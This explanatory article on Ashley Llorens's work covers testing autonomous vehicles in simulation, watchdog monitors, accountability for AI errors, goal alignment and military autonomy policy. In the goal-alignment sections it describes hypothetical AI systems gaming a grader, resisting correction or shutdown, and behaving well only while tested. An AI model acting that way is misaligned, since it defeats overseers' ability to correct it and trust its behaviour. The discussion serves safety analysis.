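Llorens and colleagues called it an enduring challenge to give operators a mental picture of how performance changes with the environment, particularly in military systems. They explained that people describe conditions with words such as "day" and "night," while a machine processes streams of measurements with code and numerical settings that came partly from programmers and partly from training. A floodlit harbor at midnight may produce camera images much like those from daytime training, while fog at noon may not. The boundary between good and poor performance therefore depends on the measurements and may not match any word that an operator would use.

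### Testing in simulation

Llorens was one of seven organizers of a workshop series in 2019 and 2020 on how to obtain assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave as intended. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) reports the group's conclusion that such evidence holds only for the assumed context, including the environment and the kinds of fault considered. Testers therefore need to try a system in many contexts, and simulation is the cheapest way to do so.

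On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Llorens described "live virtual constructive" simulation as a bridge to the real world. Many simulated machines first learn in parallel. People then join the simulation, so developers can see how they and the machines work together. Finally, real vehicles replace some of the simulated ones. For example, a real boat might maneuver on open water with three simulated boats. This exposes the boat to real waves and its operator to a crowded situation without risking a collision. But the simulated boats still behave as their programmers expected boats to behave, just as APL's earlier sonar simulator could reproduce only the effects in its model of the sea.

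Simulated missions are easy to run, but there are too many to run them all. Five features of a scenario with 100 possible values each make ten billion combinations. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) described APL software that searches for the most informative scenarios. The simulated undersea vehicle had to complete a mission and reach a recovery point before its fuel ran out. Its sonar could detect obstacles up to 100 meters away, but not the no-go areas it also had to avoid, so for those it relied on its own estimate of its position.

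The software looked for "performance boundaries," where a small change in the scenario makes a large change in the result. In one example, a slight shift of one obstacle determined whether the vehicle collided or returned safely. The software first built a statistical model from a set of simulated missions to predict the vehicle's scores in other scenarios. It then picked new scenarios where the predicted scores varied most and where it had few results, ran them, and updated the model. Afterward it paired neighboring scenarios that had ended differently. Engineers could study these pairs to see what changed the vehicle's behavior, and could save expensive trials at sea for cases where the result was in doubt.

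An earlier version of the method assumed that the same scenario always ends in the same way. Underwater, the outcome can vary because currents push the vehicle and errors in its position estimate accumulate. Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each one 10 times. In three runs of one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely in one, stayed safe but failed its mission in another, and completed its mission but broke a safety rule in the third. Its planning software did not account for error in the estimated position, so even small errors caused failures. Llorens had described this problem, and these tests put it in a form that engineers could measure.

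As the navigation error grew, the boundary between success and failure widened until it covered the entire test space and became useless as a guide. Mullins and colleagues therefore replaced pass-or-fail results with continuous measures, such as the vehicle's distance from its destination. The resulting boundaries stayed sharp even when the vehicle consistently missed its target. Engineers would therefore know to repair the navigation, since the vehicle's decisions were stable. The researchers tested the new analysis on 863,000 valid simulated missions. It could handle 66 measures in about 20 seconds, while the old method needed about two hours.

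All these results come from simulation and depend on what people put into it. Experts still have to define success, and the search varies only the features that engineers have chosen to vary. If nobody includes fishing nets, the search will never find a scenario in which the vehicle runs into one.

### Watchdogs and proofs

Some failures will get past any test, so Llorens and colleagues also listed onboard watchdogs among APL's lines of research. A watchdog is a separate program that monitors a system during use and intervenes when the system approaches a limit. It might check each planned move of an undersea vehicle and order the vehicle to surface if a move is unsafe. Because a watchdog can be much simpler than the program it supervises, engineers can check it more thoroughly. Topcu and colleagues recommended this kind of arrangement for neural networks and other components that are hard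 to verify directly.

A watchdog needs accurate measurements and a safe action to fall back on. In the mission that Mullins and colleagues simulated, a watchdog that used the vehicle's faulty position estimate would have let it enter a no-go area. A vehicle under ice also cannot fall back on surfacing.

Formal methods offer a stronger guarantee because they prove mathematically that a design meets a specification in every case the specification covers, including untested ones. For example, engineers might prove that a vehicle will stay 50 meters from every obstacle on its map, provided that the current never exceeds a certain speed, but the proof would not cover a rock missing from the map.

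Perception is especially hard to verify because nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. Topcu and colleagues concluded that engineers may be able to prove properties of a vehicle's controls, but checks on neural networks for perception would have to be statistical. Llorens and colleagues cited APL work on guaranteeing a network's performance for finite sets of examples. Such a guarantee is valuable for cases that must never go wrong, but it doesn't cover unforeseen cases like the stuffed unicorn.

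Systems that keep learning also change after the proof or test is finished. Topcu and colleagues therefore wanted engineers to verify a design provisionally, keep checking its assumptions during use, and revise it. They acknowledged that this is circular, because a system needs assurance before wide use but can't be completely assured without it. Llorens had taken a similar view in the podcast, where he compared putting AI into the real world to a series of scientific experiments whose results developers should share. This is realistic, but it means some of the evidence will come from failures that affect people outside the laboratory.

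### The Institute for Assured Autonomy

Johns Hopkins University committed $30 million in 2020 to establish the Institute for Assured Autonomy, which APL runs jointly with the university's Whiting School of Engineering, according to APL's *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*. Its first co-directors were Anton Dahbura and Cara LaPointe, one of Llorens's co-authors on the 2021 article. In *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021) wrote that nobody could yet vouch that autonomous systems would always be safe, secure, ethical and reliable, and that no "pixie dust" would make them so.

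The institute divides its work into three pillars. The first, technology, covers the reliability and security of the machines themselves. One early project combined physical models, neural networks and formal verification. Another developed tests to check whether a new version of a program introduces new failures. These tests matter because developers keep changing their software, as the engineers on the X-62A did.

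The second pillar, the "ecosystem," deals with many machines and people sharing the same space. Its projects included a traffic management system for low-flying drones and monitors for machine-learning programs that control a city's infrastructure. A drone that is safe alone may not be safe among hundreds of others, and testing one machine at a time would miss this.

The third area of work is policy and governance. One project aimed to develop rules for autonomous vehicles alongside the technology and to check those rules in simulation. LaPointe and colleagues wanted policy to bring communities' priorities into the requirements for autonomous systems. This addresses a weakness shared by the technical methods. A proof or simulation can cover only the harms that somebody thought to include, and the people who will live with a system may think of harms that its engineers do not.

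The first ten projects shared $6.5 million over two years, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society* (2021). LaPointe and colleagues described the projects' goals, so their article is better evidence of the institute's priorities than of its success. James Bellingham, an undersea robotics specialist, became executive director in 2021, and the program of a December 2025 workshop, Johns Hopkins University's *Humans in an Autonomous and Robotic World*, still lists him in that post. The Intelligent Systems Center works closely with the institute. Its own research now includes control software that adapts to conditions outside its training and methods for evaluating generative AI, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Robust and Resilient Artificial Intelligence*.

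## Accountability, goal alignment and military use

Llorens thought AI called for a different idea of accountability. In the 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, he observed that after a plane crash or a corporate scandal, people ask what went wrong in that case and expect somebody to fix it. He thought this approach suited machine learning badly, because its programs are statistical and it is very hard to establish that any one answer was valid. He suggested holding a system accountable for everything it did in April, for example, rather than for what it did on Wednesday. He called this "ensemble validity."

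### A month of decisions

In an invented example, a hospital uses a program to decide which brain scans a doctor should see at once, and it accepts errors in up to 2% of cases. In April the program makes 35 errors in 1,000 decisions. If its true error rate were exactly 2%, it would make 20 errors in an average month. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves that number, would be

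√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

The 15 extra errors amount to about 3.4 standard errors. Luck would very rarely produce so many, so the hospital has good evidence that the program exceeds the limit. One error on Wednesday would show very little, because even a program that meets the limit makes an error about once in every 50 scans.

The method needs many decisions. In 50 scans, a program with a true error rate of 2% would make three or more errors about 8% of the time, so three errors would not be convincing evidence even though they are triple the permitted rate. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If one faulty scanner caused all 15 extra errors on the same afternoon, the hospital should repair the scanner before concluding that the program is at fault.

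An average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose the program makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions in May, which is 1% and well within the limit. If all 10 are among the 100 patients with metal implants, the program is wrong for one in ten of those patients. To find this, someone at the hospital would have to think of counting patients with implants separately.

Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics and was the podcast's other guest, called Llorens's proposal "one possibility." She said accountability was one of seven requirements in the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, and that it was hard to define and needed much more discussion among the people affected. Earlier in the conversation, she had argued that developers should study the structure of a program's errors as well as their number. Llorens later adopted her phrase for that structure, the "error landscape."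 Studying it is the right remedy for the problem with the implants because it makes developers look at where the errors fall.

There is also a legal objection. If the program missed a stroke on a patient's scan, a court would have to decide whether the mistake caused the injury and whether somebody owes the patient compensation. The program's good results for other patients in April would not settle either question, though they would help to show whether the hospital acted reasonably in using the program. Llorens acknowledged that the legal system looks for individual accountability, but he did not explain how an injured person would get redress under his proposal.

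The two kinds of accountability can work together. The hospital can use monthly results to decide whether to keep the program, and investigators can use detailed records to find out what happened to one patient. In the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), a military advisory panel that included Llorens recommended such records, saying that a machine should keep an unalterable and understandable account of the reasoning behind its actions. Since a program cannot pay damages, the people who built, approved or kept using it must answer for the harm in either case.

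### The genie

Counting errors requires a correct definition of an error. A system can follow its instructions exactly and still cause a disaster. After the host of the podcast from The Pew Charitable Trusts compared AI to Aladdin's lamp, Llorens said that a genie grants the literal wish, "which may not be exactly what you want." Goal alignment is the problem of making the literal instruction match what the person wants.

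He asked the host to imagine a machine with a person's mental abilities but a blank brain, which could teach itself any task. If somebody told it to end world hunger efficiently, the most efficient way would be to kill everybody, because then nobody would be hungry.

Given this instruction, the machine would search for the cheapest plan that reduces the number of hungry people to zero. Feeding everyone would achieve this, but at great cost every year. Killing everyone would also achieve it, and nothing in the instruction gives survival any value. If a rule prohibited killing, the machine would look for the next cheapest plan, which might be a drug that suppresses appetite. People would have to anticipate every bad plan or convey what they care about in a way that covers plans they never imagined.

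Llorens concluded that goal alignment becomes a greater concern as goals become more abstract. An order to end hunger can go wrong in far more ways than an order to put a tube in a cup.

His example was deliberately extreme, and it is now dated in one respect, because current language models are not blank brains. They have learned from vast amounts of human writing and can easily infer that someone who wants to end hunger does not want mass murder. But being able to infer what people want does not guarantee that a system will pursue it. If training rewards a model for satisfying a grader, the model may learn to satisfy the grader even when it could correctly describe what its developers intended.

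### Safety research and general AI

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Llorens contrasted academic researchers who work on theory and look centuries ahead with applied researchers who build machines and look decades ahead. He hoped to bring the two groups together by posing the long-term problems in terms of real systems and the uncertainty those systems face.

Johns Hopkins APL's roadmap team took the same position in 2020. It said that academic AI safety research had largely focused on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and offered to help connect that research with the practical difficulties of building systems. The team called goal alignment a grand challenge that would take decades.

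Researchers who worry about existential risk have a good argument against starting from today's machines. Engineers normally learn from failures, and Llorens compared putting AI into the world to a series of experiments. Learning this way works only if people survive the failures and can still correct the machine. A very capable machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not achieve the goal if somebody switched it off or changed it. For the same reason, it might behave well during tests. Researchers would then need a solution before anyone built such a machine, and experience with simpler systems might not supply one.

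The field was also closer to engineering than the team's remark suggests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, used the example of an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster, or switch off its own vision so that it would see no mess. The paper also listed the problem of how a system behaves in conditions unlike its training, which Llorens had encountered in sonar work years earlier.

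The urgency of this work depends on how soon very capable systems arrive. In 2019 Llorens told the Pew podcast that he did not know whether "completely general intelligence" would come in his lifetime, though he expected machines to perform tasks with increasing autonomy over the coming decades. His doubt is much harder to defend in late 2026, because the same general-purpose models now write software, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and work for long periods without help.

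These models are still uneven, and skill with text and code does not enable a robot to search an unfamiliar building, so fully general intelligence has not arrived. But Llorens doubted that it would arrive within a lifetime, and most of this progress took seven years. The roadmap team scheduled goal alignment for the long term, after 2030. If general systems arrive before then, their developers will need a solution sooner than the team planned.

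### A seat on the panels

While he ran the Intelligent Systems Center, Llorens also joined several groups that advised the government on military AI. He sat on panels set up for particular studies by the Defense Science Board, a committee of civilian experts that advises the Department of Defense, and by the Naval Studies Board of the National Academies. The podcast's introduction credits him with serving on the boards themselves.

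| Body | Subject | Llorens's role |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 2016 study | Wider military use of autonomy | One of 57 members, under two chairs |
| Defense Science Board, 2020 task force | Defeating enemy autonomous systems and protecting American ones | One of ten members, under two chairs |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organization | AI and national security | One of 22 members of its task force |
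| Naval Studies Board committee | Keeping naval data reliable when an enemy attacks it | Member; the study was classified |

A Microsoft publications page credits the 2016 study to Ruth David, Paul Nielsen and Llorens. David and Nielsen were the chairs, but the study itself lists Llorens only as a member. The conclusions are the panel's, and the study does not identify which of them he proposed or supported.

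In the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *APL's Chief of Intelligent Systems Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence*, Llorens said that the CNAS task force let him explain the Defense Department's particular needs and represent APL "as a trusted voice." He said the naval committee's key question was how to bring military, commercial and public data together at the right time and place. His CNAS profile, *Ashley J. Llorens*, lists *American Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with four others.

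He said the 2020 task force considered how to make American systems more robust while countering an enemy's use of the same technology. The panel found in its final report (Defense Science Board, 2020) that the government was concentrating on fielding autonomous systems and paying very little attention to defeating an enemy's, apart from its many programs against drones. It recommended a senior official for this work, with the same authority as the leaders of autonomy programs but independent of them.

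The task force took a broad view of attacks, in which an enemy might destroy a machine, confuse its sensors, corrupt its training data or cause its operator to stop trusting it. APL had already shown how easy it could be to confuse a machine's sensors by placing a small patch on a person, which made a vision program identify the person as a teddy bear. Attacks on trust are harder to counter with better engineering. A commander who wrongly believes that a machine has failed will not use it, which benefits the enemy as much as destroying it would.

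### The case for faster adoption

The 2016 panel concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and that the Defense Department must adopt it faster. Machines could make decisions faster than people could, as missile defense and cyber operations require, work where communications fail, and keep soldiers out of danger. Rivals could buy much of the same technology on the open market, and the panel expected many of them to accept fewer restrictions on its lethal use.

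The panel wanted independent teams to look for weaknesses throughout a system's life, and it warned that both over-trust and under-trust would lead to misuse. But *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticized the panel for not examining catastrophic failures in any depth.

Six of the panel's 57 members worked at APL, including APL's director. The panel recommended that staff from government laboratories and University-Affiliated Research Centers, such as APL, build demonstrations of autonomy. It also proposed a $40 million drone experiment in which one of these centers could take part. APL could therefore benefit from advice that its own staff helped give, though this does not make the advice wrong.

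Zenko wrote in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* that the study made no specific recommendations on fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive use. That is hard to reconcile with the study's eighteenth recommendation, a $60 million experiment with a minefield of autonomous lethal undersea vehicles. A large unmanned submarine would travel to the area and release smaller vehicles based on torpedoes. These would wait or search, compare the sounds and radio signals of passing ships with a database, and steer toward a target when they recognized one. The experiment would use simulated explosives. In a real minefield, people might control the vehicles mainly by sending an activation signal, perhaps disguised as the noise of sea animals.

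Such a minefield poses the same problem as the sonar work of Llorens's early career, except that the software's classifications trigger attacks. Suppose that 1,000 fishing boats and 10 warships pass through, and the software identifies 99% of each correctly. It would mistake 10 fishing boats for warships and correctly identify about 10 warships, so about half of its attacks would hit fishing boats even though its overall accuracy was 99%.

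### Limits on autonomous weapons

The roadmap team recognized that giving weapons the authority to act was controversial. It called for a system's possible actions to be based on "values, ethics, and mission objectives." This is a sound principle, but the team did not specify whose values would count, which actions those values would rule out, or what should happen when ethics and the mission conflict. Llorens did not answer these questions in his two 2019 podcasts, where he spoke of robots entering dangerous places in place of people and took no position on autonomous weapons.

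The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promotes the laws of war, wants definite limits on weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description of a target, so the person who activated it does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where it will strike. The ICRC argues that this endangers civilians, makes it harder to obey the law, and leaves life-and-death decisions to sensors and software.

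In May 2021 the ICRC asked governments to adopt new binding rules banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would restrict the kinds of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which forces could use them, and would require effective human supervision. The undersea minefield would target ships, so the ban on targeting people might not cover it. Meeting the other rules would still be difficult in waters full of fishing boats, especially if operators could rarely communicate with the minefield.

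Defenders of these weapons reply that existing law governs them. The 2016 panel cited the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which does not specifically prohibit autonomy in weapons. According to the manual, autonomy can help forces follow the law. A homing munition may hit a military target more accurately, and a mine that deactivates itself is less dangerous to civilians afterward. The panel also pointed to the department's testing and approval process and expected commanders to oversee most autonomous combat systems directly.

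The homing munition is a good argument against banning all autonomy, but it doesn't address the ICRC's main concern, because a person has usually chosen that munition's target and the machine only helps to hit it. Oversight also has limits. As the panel described, people who are busy with another task are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine and diagnosing what has gone wrong. The argument about rivals is strongest for defenses against fast attacks, where waiting for a person could mean losing a ship. It is weaker against a treaty, because a treaty would aim to restrict the rivals too. However, governments would struggle to check what software a weapon contains.

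Much of the remaining dispute depends on whether a commander can predict what a weapon will do. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and not to attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. These are judgments about particular attacks, so a good average record cannot replace them. But a commander who knew how often a weapon misidentified fishing boats in similar waters could use that figure to help decide whether to launch it. Ensemble validity can therefore serve as evidence for an individual decision, for which the commander remains accountable.

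The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike, but under the directive senior officials must give extra review to weapons that select and attack targets on their own, with exceptions that include some defensive systems supervised by people. The department kept both requirements when it revised the directive in January 2023.

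In June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, intended to combine and improve drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set deadlines for establishing it.

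Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the department's definitions need an update and that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters because it determines which weapons must go through the extra review.
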